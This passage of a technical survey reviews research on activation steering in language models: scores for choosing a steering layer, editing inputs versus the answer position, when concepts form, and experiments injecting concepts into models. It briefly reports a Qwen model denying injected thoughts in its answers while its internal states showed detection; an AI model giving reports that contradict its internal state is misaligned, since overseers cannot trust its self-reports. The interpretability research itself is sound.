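The logit lens can score only single-token answers, so Billa designed all his families around them. This works for capitals and weekdays but less well for concepts that people can express in many ways, because a model that has recognized something as dangerous might be about to write "risky" or "unsafe". In Gemma-2-2B, the dangerous-or-safe family had a peak A_lin of zero. The positive-or-negative sentiment family reached 13%, and steering changed the answer's probability by only 1.9 points, although other researchers have successfully steered sentiment from the middle layers. Billa suggests several extensions that he hasn't systematically tested, such as scoring only the first token of an answer or adding up the probabilities of all tokens that express the concept.

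Studies of traits and behaviours have found quite different layers to be best for steering. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) swept the layers of four models over a range of datasets. In each model, one layer was best for many of the datasets: layer 13 in Llama-2-7B, 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B, 30 in Llama-2-70B and 14 in Gemma-2-2B-IT, at depths of 38–54%. The study repeated the sweep in the Llama and Qwen models on the datasets where steering had worked worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

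This is the strongest evidence against choosing the layer concept by concept, at least for concepts of this kind. By contrast, Billa found that steering at layer 13 did nothing for facts in the base version of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The models and tasks aren't identical, but the kind of concept probably explains part of the difference. One plausible reason is that a trait affects how the model weighs the available answers, which later layers still have to do, while a vector for a fact has to supply the answer itself.

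### Three scores that need no steering runs

For traits, then, the question is whether choosing a layer for each trait works better than using one good middle layer. Three groups have proposed scores that predict the best layer from the contrast pairs alone. Each score starts from the displacements δᵢ, the differences within individual pairs, and uses information that disappears when they are averaged into the steering vector v.

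Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add up two quantities, discriminability and consistency:

S = D + C

D = B / (B + W)

C = average of cos(δᵢ, v) over all pairs

To compute D, the researcher projects all the states onto the steering direction. B is the variation between the two groups along that direction, and W is the variation within them. D is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and tightly packed, and close to 0 when they overlap. C is close to 1 when all the pairs point the same way as their average. The method reuses activations already recorded to build the vector, so it needs almost no extra computation.

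Prompt-boundary alignment, which Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, leaves out the separation between the groups and compares the displacements with one another:

A = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all combinations of two different displacements

They measure the displacements at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If 500 contrasts that share only the concept all move the state in the same direction, that layer probably has a general representation of the concept. The vector they add is instead the average over the tokens of the response, because it steered better.

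Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, measure how widely the displacements are scattered. One can picture each displacement as a point in space and join the points with straight lines so that all of them are connected and the total length is as small as possible. This network is called a minimum spanning tree. To build it, one connects the two nearest points, then the next nearest, and so on, leaving out any line between points that are already connected. The score is the total length of the lines:

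L = sum of the lengths of all lines in the minimum spanning tree

The method first rescales every coordinate to the same variance, so that it doesn't choose a layer just because its activations are large. It then measures each layer's tree and picks the layer with the longest one.

The three contrast pairs from the earlier example, with the displacements (2, −1), (4, 1) and (3, −3), show how the scores differ. Suppose a second layer has the same two group means but every state lies twice as far from the mean of its group. The displacements there are (1, −1), (5, 3) and (3, −5), and the steering vector is still (3, −1). Without the rescaling step, the scores are:

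| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability D | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Consistency C | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Prompt-boundary alignment A | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| TopoSteer, tree length L | 5.06 | 10.13 |

LayerNavigator and prompt-boundary alignment favour the first layer, and TopoSteer favours the second. Nguyen and colleagues generalize part of this with a theorem that stretching the variation within the groups, while keeping their means fixed, always lengthens the tree and lowers discriminability.

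 The theorem does not show that a longer tree means better steering, which remains an empirical claim.

Scattered displacements make the average a worse summary of each pair, but they are still a good sign, probably because of how the contrast pairs are built. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and end in "Yes" or "No". At layer 0, the state at the answer is little more than the embedding of that word, so every displacement is either "Yes" minus "No" or the reverse, and the points sit in two tight clumps. As the layers bring in information from the question, the clumps spread out and the tree gets longer. A long tree may therefore indicate that the answer's state contains much of the question's content. One very long line between two clumps can also make the tree long, so Nguyen and colleagues report the longest line's share of the tree's length as a warning.

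### How much better than a random layer?

The case for choosing a layer for each concept starts with a test of one trait, conscientiousness, in Llama-8B-Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues steered the model at different layers and compared the results with those of the unsteered model. Steering at early layers changed the results little, steering at layer 15 improved them, and steering at some other layers made them worse. Layer 15 is almost exactly the middle of the model's 32 layers, so the test supports the usual practice of steering at the middle as much as it supports searching for the best layer for each concept.

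They then compared the methods on six traits, using about 700 contrast pairs to compute each vector and 100 other questions to test it. The figures are the average probability, in percent, that the model gives the answer matching the trait when steered at one layer:

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
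| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

TopoSteer's largest gain is on Llama-8B, where it scores 5.8 points above the unsteered model. Steering at a random layer already gains 2.4 points, about two-fifths of that. Compared with a random layer, choosing the layer with TopoSteer adds 3.4 points and choosing it with LayerNavigator adds 1.2. A fixed middle layer would probably be harder to beat than a random one, given the profile for conscientiousness.

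In Qwen-7B, the choice of layer hardly matters. All the methods land within 0.7 points of the unsteered model, and with 100 test questions per trait, differences that small could be noise. But the model still had room to improve at 85%. A method that tries out layers on labelled examples and then picks several for each input reached 89.0% on the same traits, against 85.9% for TopoSteer, when both were averaged over one, two and three steered layers. Choosing layers by the geometric score did not achieve that gain. Across all five models, the trial-based method averaged 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, and took about twice as long.

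In Qwen-3B, TopoSteer gained almost nothing in its standard form, but a variant that first scales every displacement to length one reached 71.8%. On conscientiousness, with three steered layers, LayerNavigator selected layers 21–23 and got 51.6%, while the variant selected layers 33–35 and got 84.9%. This shows that steering a trait can require late layers in some models. In Llama-8B, however, the standard form did better than the variant. If users have to steer the model to find out which form to use, they lose much of the benefit of a score that needs no steering.

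The studies also disagree about discriminability (D). Choosing a layer by D alone did worse than choosing one at random in three of the five models. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that a similar measure, d′, reliably identifies the best layer. d′ is usually defined as the distance between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For groups of equal size, D then equals d′² / (d′² + 4), so the two measures would rank layers identically if computed from the same activations. The disagreement must therefore come from the models, the datasets or the processing details, which suggests that none of these scores is yet safe to use without a check.

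### Narrowing the search

Robertson and colleagues make a more modest claim for their score, prompt-boundary alignment: they use it to shorten the search, but still choose the layer based on steering runs. Their 20 concepts include apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. A language model judged how well each steered response expressed the concept and how coherent it was. An optimizer then looked for the best combination of layer and steering strength within 50 trials.

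Robertson and colleagues restricted the optimizer to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, which cut the average number of trials it needed to get within 5% of its eventual best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The quality of the final result hardly changed. The number of trials fell by 39.8% on average across three models and by 42.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, where 15 layers are less than a fifth of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 layers are more than half of the network, so the restriction narrows the search less.

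The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. This happened mainly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response peaked at different layers. Researchers can check for this before steering and search more widely if necessary.

In their experiments, some concepts could be steered over a broad range of layers and strengths, others only over a narrow one. If a benchmark tests every concept at the same layer and strength, a concept with a narrow range may look impossible to steer only because that setting falls outside its range.

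A better layer can't rescue every concept, though. Robertson and colleagues compared the alignment of displacements from the same question with the alignment of all displacements, and call the ratio granularity:

G = average cosine within a question / average cosine over all displacements

A ratio near 1 means that the concept has a similar direction across questions. A high ratio means that the displacements point in similar directions within each question but in different directions between questions, so their average fits none of them well. Higher granularity correlated with longer optimization (0.44) and lower final scores (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, but they suggest that steering for some concepts should be adapted to each prompt.

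### A different layer for each input

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) apply that idea to the choice of layer. Steering a model towards positive sentiment might involve concepts such as acting for a film review and flavour for a restaurant review, and the model may represent these concepts at different depths. They first prove that this can happen by constructing a tiny model with four tokens, in which two inputs need steering at the first layer and two at the second.

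They then measured it in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 13 datasets of two-choice questions about traits and risky behaviours. Their measure, steerability, comes from *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers at each strength, and fitted a straight line to those differences. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

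The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen, which has 40. Using the best layer for every question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because picking the highest of 32 or 40 steerability slopes for each question can't do worse than using the fixed layer, and the picks will include some slopes that are high by chance.

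A usable method has to predict the layer before steering. Where to Steer turns the prompt into a vector with a text-embedding model from OpenAI and passes it to a small neural network, which outputs a layer. To train the network, Gadgil and colleagues ran a full sweep of the layers on each training question. Choosing a good fixed layer also requires a sweep, so the method takes little more compute. Unlike LayerNavigator and TopoSteer, however, it needs steering runs.

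They tested it with two kinds of steering vector, the ordinary difference of means and Learn to Steer, a method in which a network computes a separate vector for each input:

| Average steerability | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference of means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Llama, Learn to Steer | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen, difference of means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
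| Qwen, Learn to Steer | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

With difference of means, the share of questions that steering pushed in the right direction also rose, from 75% to 85% in Llama but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The gains persisted when text added to the prompts encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and there were also gains in the larger Qwen3-32B. On open-ended questions, the predicted layers helped in seven of eight comparisons. For safety in Llama, difference-of-means steering had a steerability of about zero at a fixed layer and 0.86 at the predicted layers.

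This is better evidence for flexible layers than the geometric scores, because the baseline is the best fixed layer for each behaviour rather than a random one. Still, the gains are a fraction of the upper limits. Gadgil and colleagues say that the predictor is only moderately accurate, probably because it lacked training data, and that a second- or third-best layer is often good enough.

The table also shows that, in these tests, adapting the vector to each input raised steerability more than adapting the layer did. In Llama, switching from one shared vector to a separate vector for each input raised steerability by 67% at a fixed layer, while switching to a separate layer for each input raised it by 19%. In Qwen, the gains were 26% and 12%.

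## The case for intervening before the concept forms

The scores in the last section are all used to find a layer where the concept is already in the model's state. Someone who wants to prevent an output may prefer to intervene earlier, on the representations from which the model will compute the concept. If the intervention changes those representations in time, the later layers never compute the concept, so there is no need to suppress it.

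Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and one layer computes "Rome" from two quantities in the state, a for "the question is about a capital" and b for "Italy":

rome = max(0, a + b − 1)

With a = b = 1, the result is 1. Lowering b to 0 before this layer changes the result to 0. If a researcher lowers b after this layer, the result stays at 1, and the researcher can then only remove "Rome" itself from everywhere later layers have copied it. Difference of means can also supply a vector for "Italy" from the embedding onwards, because the word is in the prompt.

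### Steering the question or the answer

Haim and McNamee compared the two kinds of edit in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. [interval] months from [month] is", one for each combination of twelve intervals and twelve months. They counted whichever of the twelve month names had the highest logit as the model's answer. By this measure, Llama got 95% of the prompts right, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

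An input-centric intervention changes the state at one of the words in the question. For example, to turn "January" into "March", it adds the mean state for March minus the mean state for January at the position of "January". An output-centric intervention changes the state at the final token, "is", from which the model predicts the answer. It adds the difference in mean state between prompts to which the model gave different answers. For both interventions, a separate vector was computed and tested at every layer.

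Take the prompt "Four months from January is", to which the answer is May. Three different edits aim at July:

| Edit | Token that receives the vector | Vector | What remains for the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | "January" | March minus January | Add four months to March |
| Interval | "Four" | Six minus Four | Add six months to January |
| Answer | "is" | July minus May | Pass the answer on to the output |

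The first two vectors contain nothing about July, so the model has to compute July from an altered question, using its usual arithmetic. The third vector contains July and has to outweigh whatever the model has already computed in favour of May.

The measure of success is the change in the model's preference between the two answers:

C = (July − May, after steering) − (July − May, before steering)

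where the month names stand for their logits. If the logits of July and May were 12 and 18 before steering and 17 and 14 afterwards (invented numbers), C would be 3 − (−6) = 9. An edit without effect scores zero.

In all three models, steering the input had the larger effect through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then steering the final token abruptly took over as the larger effect for the last third. Steering the interval gave the same pattern as steering the month, which is a useful check because a vector made from month names might have directly influenced an answer that is also a month. The pattern also held for days of the week and hours on a clock, and by one measure the crossover fell within 2.5% of the same depth across the three tasks.

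Parts of this result follow from how a transformer works. At the embedding, adding March minus January to "January" gives exactly the embedding of "March", so the model processes a different question. Only the experiment shows how far into the network such an edit keeps working. The architecture also explains why output steering fails in early layers. The final token is the same word in every prompt, so at the embedding its mean state is the same for every answer and the steering vector is zero. The vector becomes useful only after attention has brought information about the month and the interval to that position.

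The crossover is the layer where the two effects are equal, and it may come before the layer where input steering stops working. Haim and McNamee also report average shifts in logits among twelve candidates, which don't measure how often the answer changed or whether the model would have continued with sensible text.

One of their follow-up experiments is harder to interpret. They gave a state the average direction of the target's states while keeping its length. At the final token, this worked in the late layers, and changing only the length did nothing. They suggest that the last state's direction determines how the logits rank, while its length only makes the softmax sharper or flatter. On the words of the question, however, changing the direction had little effect at any depth. In the earliest layers, the state at "January" is hardly more than the word's embedding, so giving it the average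 direction of "March" should work almost as well as typing "March". The explanation about logits doesn't apply to the words of the question, and the failure there remains unexplained.

### How the chance closes

An edit at the "January" token can affect the answer only through attention. In each block, every position computes a key and a value from its current state. A later position compares its query with these keys and takes in an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. If a head in block 16 copies "January" to the final token, an edit to the state after block 15 changes what the head copies. An edit after block 16 is too late, because the final token already holds the original month.

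The final token can copy what it needs from the other tokens in just two blocks. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums with three numbers. After the first 15 blocks, they replaced each token's state with its average over prompts in which the other numbers varied, so that no state contained information about the numbers elsewhere in the sum. They then let the final token attend to the others for two blocks and cut it off from them for the rest of the network. This reduced model solved 99.5% of the sums the intact model had solved. When they delayed the copying by one more block, performance collapsed.

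In this model, the final token collects the numbers in blocks 16 and 17 of 32, so layer 15, the usual middle layer, would be the last point at which an edit to any of the numbers can fully reach the answer. This point may differ between numbers, because the head that attends to the first number is in block 17 and the heads that attend to the other two are in block 16.

The same reduced model solved at most 2% of short Python programs or word problems about cookies. Those prompts probably require the tokens to exchange information earlier, for instance to establish who has which cookies. The timing found for sums therefore can't be assumed to hold for other prompts.

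Swapping hidden states between prompts shows more directly how late an intervention can work. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) tests this in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which all have 32 layers, using questions about the capitals of 194 countries. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the researchers replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. Up to a certain layer, the swap made the models answer "Paris", but in the top third of the network it had no effect and they answered "Rome".

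Some of their other tests suggest a much later deadline. When they filled the earlier positions with noise, a model trained for mathematics could still do simple sums only if the noise came in the top tenth of the layers. Skipping attention in the upper layers ruined the sums whichever layer it started from. But these edits also affected the marker at the start of the text, to which many heads attend by default, so the damage may have had little to do with the numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues left that connection in place because removing it severely harmed performance.

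Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the same question in Llama 3.1. In the 70B model, they skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a maths problem. Skipping a layer in the second half changed almost nothing at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. In the 8B model, they erased one token's state at a time by replacing it with an average. For a sum, the erasures had an effect until about the middle of the network. The samples are small, since most experiments used ten problems and the erasures were on individual prompts.

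The pattern is similar for images. LLaVA-NeXT 7B is a language model that receives a picture as a series of image tokens placed among the words. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for 50 random pairs of image classes and added them to all the image tokens. Steering worked better at earlier layers. To find out why, they set the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In the early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on their coherence, apparently because the necessary information had already passed to the text tokens. However, coherence here meant little more than grammatical text, so a fluent description of the wrong picture could have scored well. The weaker effect of steering at later layers is better evidence that the information had moved.

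Experiments with rhyme suggest that the deadline for intervening also depends on the model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete couplets whose first line ended in a word such as "fright", and replaced the state at that word with the state from a line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the state at the following line break began to work, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying of rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried still produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions.

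Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such handover. Edits at the rhyme word worked at every layer that Ma and Rui report, though they must fail at the output of the last layer, because no attention follows it. This doesn't contradict the result of Csordás and colleagues for the same Llama model. Skipping a late layer, as they did, leaves the rhyme in the state, where later tokens can still attend to it, while Ma and Rui replaced the whole state.

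| Source | Model | What the researchers changed | Depth at which it stopped mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Image tokens | 38% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme word | 48% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens of a sum | About 50% |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Access to the numbers in a sum | 53% |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Three models with 32 layers | Country | About 67% |
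| Haim and McNamee | Three models of 7–8B | Month or interval | About 67% (crossover) |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Rhyme word | No clear limit |

The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of the deadlines for intervening fall between 38% and 67% of the model's depth. Abstract concepts may not become readable until 35–45%, so an operator who waits to read a concept may have few or no layers left in which to change its source.

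### Editing the last position instead

If the source of a concept can't be edited, one can edit a later position, where the concept is about to appear, but this leaves the earlier positions unchanged. A model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed and reuses them for each new token. After an edit at the end of the prompt, the model therefore still uses keys and values computed from the original text for the earlier words.

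Ma and Rui tested edits on rhyming couplets. When they replaced the state at the line break in all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B at once, the new rhyme appeared in 2% of completions. Replacing the state at the rhyme word in the same way produced it in 75%. The line break contained readable information about the coming rhyme, but the model seems to have taken the rhyme from the original word. In Gemma-3-27B, where the line break does matter, the new rhyme appeared in 67% of completions after the line-break edit and 85% after the rhyme-word edit.

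Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found much the same with ordinary steering vectors. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a difference of means at a single token. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all of them, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and even there it was slightly weaker than steering at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information bypasses the edited line break and reaches the second line directly from the unedited rhyme word. In Gemma-2-9B they found two attention heads that supply the rhyme while the model writes that line, and both attend to the rhyme word as well as to the line break.

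### Words the model has already written

Once the model has written "wedding", the word becomes input to the next forward pass. Its embedding already contains the concept, so no layer comes early enough to intercept it at that position.

The words leading up to a concept can also bring it back. Unsteered, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered the end of the first line towards words like "night", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". After "bathed in a golden", the word "light" is likely whatever the first line was. To test this more generally, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and it produced the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as the original rhyme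 for unsteered ones, so much of the information about the rhyme was already in the remaining text.

The same happened with questions. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they reached the noun. If an operator waits until the noun to suppress "eye", the model may already have written "an". To prevent an unwanted word, the operator has to start steering before the model writes the words that lead up to it, or else steer at every new token.

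### Learned perturbations in early layers

All the input edits so far require knowing which words to change and what to change them into. The 2024 blog post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes an early attempt to work without that knowledge. It starts from the hypothesis, similar to the four stages of inference, that the middle layers turn simple elements of meaning into a plan for the text. If so, a small push at an early layer might switch the model to a different plan.

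The method looks for a vector θ that, added at an early layer such as layer 6, changes the states at a later one, such as layer 10, as much as possible. In simplified form, it solves

maximize Σ ‖h₁₀(θ) − h₁₀(0)‖ over all tokens, with ‖θ‖ = R

by gradient ascent. The length R is fixed, because otherwise the largest vector would always win. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and a single prompt is enough to train them.

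Steering had no effect when R, the length of the vector, was small, and the model wrote gibberish when R was large. In most of the examples, a narrow range in between changed the substance of the text but kept it fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the unsteered text. The post's explanation is that deep networks dampen most disturbances, so a vector with a large effect for its size must point in a direction that later layers use.

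This approach needs no contrast pairs, but its objective doesn't specify a concept. The researcher learns what a vector does by reading the steered text, and most of the post's evidence consists of such readings. The method shows that interventions at early layers can have large effects on the output, but it gives no way to target a particular concept and keep it from forming. Vectors trained towards a chosen output are better suited to that, and they can work at many layers.

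### What acting early costs

The main drawback of intervening early is that the operator must know which inputs will produce the concept. A calendar problem has two such inputs, each a single word. It is much less clear which words in a prompt to edit to make a model less conscientious, or to stop an insult that might draw on anything in a long conversation. If the model can compute the concept from several sources, changing one may not be enough. Rajaram and colleagues avoided the problem by steering every image token, which is harder to justify when the tokens are the user's own words.

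An early edit also passes through more computation, which can change its effect. If a model is bad at calendar arithmetic, turning "January" into "March" won't reliably give July, and Qwen got 30% of the prompts wrong even without an edit. The edit also changes anything else that depends on the edited word. A model that also had to repeat the starting month would probably say March.

The extra computation can also be useful. When Rajaram and colleagues showed a model a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered it towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The later layers had fitted the pizza into an outdoor scene. A late push towards the word "pizza" would have been unlikely to do this. But the operator had asked only for pizza and would have had trouble predicting the picnic.

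At the embedding, input-centric steering of a single word amounts to rewriting the prompt, which is easier to do directly. Steering is more useful in the layers between the embedding and the copying, where the state at a word also contains what the model has computed about it from the preceding text. There, a vector can in principle change one aspect of the word without changing the others. This range is about fifteen layers for sums in Llama-3-8B and about twelve for pictures in LLaVA-NeXT.

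## When a concept counts as formed

Intervening before a concept forms requires a way to tell when it forms. Researchers use at least five tests, and one concept in one model can pass them at layers far apart:

| Test | The concept counts as formed at the first layer where |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | a small neural network can recover it from the state |
| Linear separability | a flat boundary divides states with the concept from states without it |
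| Output alignment | its direction, read through the unembedding, points at the tokens that express it |
| Report | the model can report it when asked |
| Causal effect | changing it in the state changes what the model writes |

Sarcasm shows how a nonlinear probe and a flat boundary can disagree. Suppose that an early state has two coordinates, one for whether the wording is positive (1) or negative (−1) and one for whether the event is good (1) or bad (−1). A remark is sarcastic when the two clash:

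| Remark | State | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, another delay" | (1, −1) | Yes |
| "How awful, I won again" | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| "Wonderful, I won again" | (1, 1) | No |
| "How awful, another delay" | (−1, −1) | No |

No straight line separates the two sarcastic remarks from the two sincere ones. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the coordinates classifies all four correctly, because the product is −1 for sarcasm and 1 otherwise. If a later layer writes the negative of this product to a third coordinate, a linear probe can separate them from then on. The logit lens would still not show sarcasm until some layer moved the information to a direction that the unembedding uses for words like "sarcastic".

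The nonlinear probe finds sarcasm at the early layer, but it seems wrong to say that the model has formed the concept there, since the probe did the multiplication. The test is useless without a limit on what the probe can compute. The token embeddings together contain the whole prompt, and the model's layers are a nonlinear function that computes everything else from them, so a powerful enough probe would find every concept at layer 0. The layer at which a concept counts as formed therefore depends on how much the researcher lets the probe compute. Billa's probe recovered some answers ten or more layers before the logit lens did. The choice of probe matters little for some other concepts. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, a small neural network classified types of failure no better than a linear probe.

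### Dating an emotion

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied three of the tests to emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model with 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27) that accepts text, sound and images.

The test of linear separability used a probe trained to distinguish five emotions in the model's states for sound recordings or images, then applied to its states for text. Accuracy reached about 56%, against 20% by chance. This test is demanding because a probe trained on images can't learn which words occur in the text examples. The test of output alignment tracked the rank of the emotion word in the logit lens over 90 prompts. The test of causal effect used a difference-of-means vector computed at each layer, with the two main directions of variation in the data removed, and added it to the model's state at a strength of 12% of the state's length. A separate classifier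 then measured how much more strongly the text expressed the emotion.

| What happens | Layer |
|---|---|
| Steering has almost no effect | 0–5 |
| Steering has its largest effect | 17 for anger, 18 for joy, 20 for sadness |
| The linear probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy | 20 |
| The emotion word enters the logit lens's top 50 | 23 |
| The linear probe is most accurate | 27 |

Depending on the test, the emotion forms anywhere from layer 17 to layer 27. The change is sharpest with the logit lens, where the emotion word typically ranked around ten-thousandth up to layer 22 and jumped to the top two at layer 23.

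Wang and colleagues read these results as a sequence in which an emotion first becomes steerable, then fully readable, and then turns into a word. The evidence that steering comes before full readability is thin. Averaged over the emotions, steering peaked between layers 18 and 20, depending on the strength, and that range includes layer 20, where the probe reached its 95% threshold. The comparison also sets a peak for steering against a threshold for the probe. Comparing the two peaks would put the probe seven layers after steering, and comparing the layers where each effect begins might give yet another result.

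The order also varies between models. In Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 32 layers, steering worked best at layer 15 and the probe at layer 25. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, which has 36, the probe worked best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. But Wang and colleagues found no clear effect when they steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once, so its steering peak may be mostly noise.

Causal effect is a poor test of formation in any case, because it also depends on how much of the network is left. Wang and colleagues propose that the effect of steering at a layer is proportional to

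(probe accuracy − θ) × (layers remaining − τ)

where θ and τ are thresholds and a negative factor counts as zero. By this formula, a concept can be perfectly readable in the last layer and impossible to steer there. The formula predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen and to within one layer in Phi-4, but missed it by nine layers in MiniCPM. Since the researchers tuned both thresholds for each model in order to predict a single number, the two successes are weak support.

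Steering can also fail at a layer where the concept is easy to read and most of the network's layers are still ahead. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that linear probes were close to their best at layer 9, yet adding a probe's direction at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. The probe may have found a direction that separates the examples but isn't the one the model uses. In the medical study, linear probes and difference-of-means vectors classified failures about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but pointed in different directions. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence about whether the concept was there, even though a successful edit is good evidence that the state contained something the model uses.

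### Asking the model

Researchers have tried the report test mostly with concepts they inserted themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice, to the states of Gemma-3-27B. The model was told that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

The model detected injections most often when the researchers added the vector in the middle of its 62 layers. In a separate test, they started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and had it name the concept. The model kept getting better at this as the injection moved towards the late layers, where a "bread" vector does little more than raise the score of the word "bread". Detection needs further processing after the injection, much of it in the MLP of layer 45. With the vector injected at layer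 37, the best layer for detecting and naming together, the model detected 39% of injections. This fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the output of the layer 45 MLP with its normal average.

Whether a model reports a concept also depends on its training and on the prompt. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the chat version, at a lower injection strength, removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%, with false alarms in 7% of the runs without an injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections in its answers while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in earlier layers. Giving it a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from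 0.3% to 39.9%. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts only about 20% of the time, even at a suitable layer and strength.

A model that doesn't report a concept may still have it in its state. These experiments measure how many layers an inserted concept needs to reach the answer. They don't directly show when a concept forms, because the researchers chose the layer at which it appeared.

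### The circularity of early vectors

A difference of means contains only what already differs between the states. At the early layer, both groups have mean (0, 0), so the steering vector for sarcasm is also (0, 0). Once a later layer has written the third coordinate, the vector becomes (0, 0, 2). The method therefore gives a usable steering vector only after the concept has formed, at least by the linear test.

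Real contrast pairs rarely cancel out exactly, which can hide the problem. Suppose every sarcastic example praises a delay and every sincere one complains about it. The group means at the early layer are then (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the vector, which is their difference, is (2, 0). It separates the examples perfectly but represents only positive wording. Adding it would make the model sound more cheerful, whether sincerely or not.

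One can check for this by testing an early vector on examples with different wording. A vector that tracks only positive wording would fail on "How awful, I won again". Wang and colleagues ran an extreme version of this check when they trained an emotion probe on images and tested it on text.

The circularity also makes failures at early layers hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues computed a new vector at every layer, so steering at layer 3 may have failed because the vector captured little of the emotion, or because even a good emotion vector has no effect that early. Adding the layer 18 vector at layer 3 could help show which, but it might also fail because the two layers represent the emotion along different directions.

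Two kinds of vector added at an early layer avoid the circularity. The first kind represents a concept's inputs, such as March minus January. The second kind is trained by gradient descent towards a chosen output, which doesn't require a difference between groups at that layer.

### Concept Allocation Zones

Looking for a single point where a concept forms may be a mistake if concepts form gradually, or more than once. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) follows seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) through the full depth of 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Henry, an independent researcher, published the first version of the paper in May and retracted several of its claims in the second version, from August 2026.

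For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 contrast pairs, and Henry recorded the state at the last token of each text. He then computed three measures at every layer:

Separation S(l) = distance between the group means / √(average total variance within the groups)

Coherence C(l) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Velocity V(l) = S(l) − S(l − 1), with S smoothed over three layers

Separation is high when the groups are far apart compared with their spread. The λs are the variances of the states from both groups together along their main directions, largest first. Coherence is therefore the share of the variation that lies along a single direction. Velocity is positive where the groups are moving apart.

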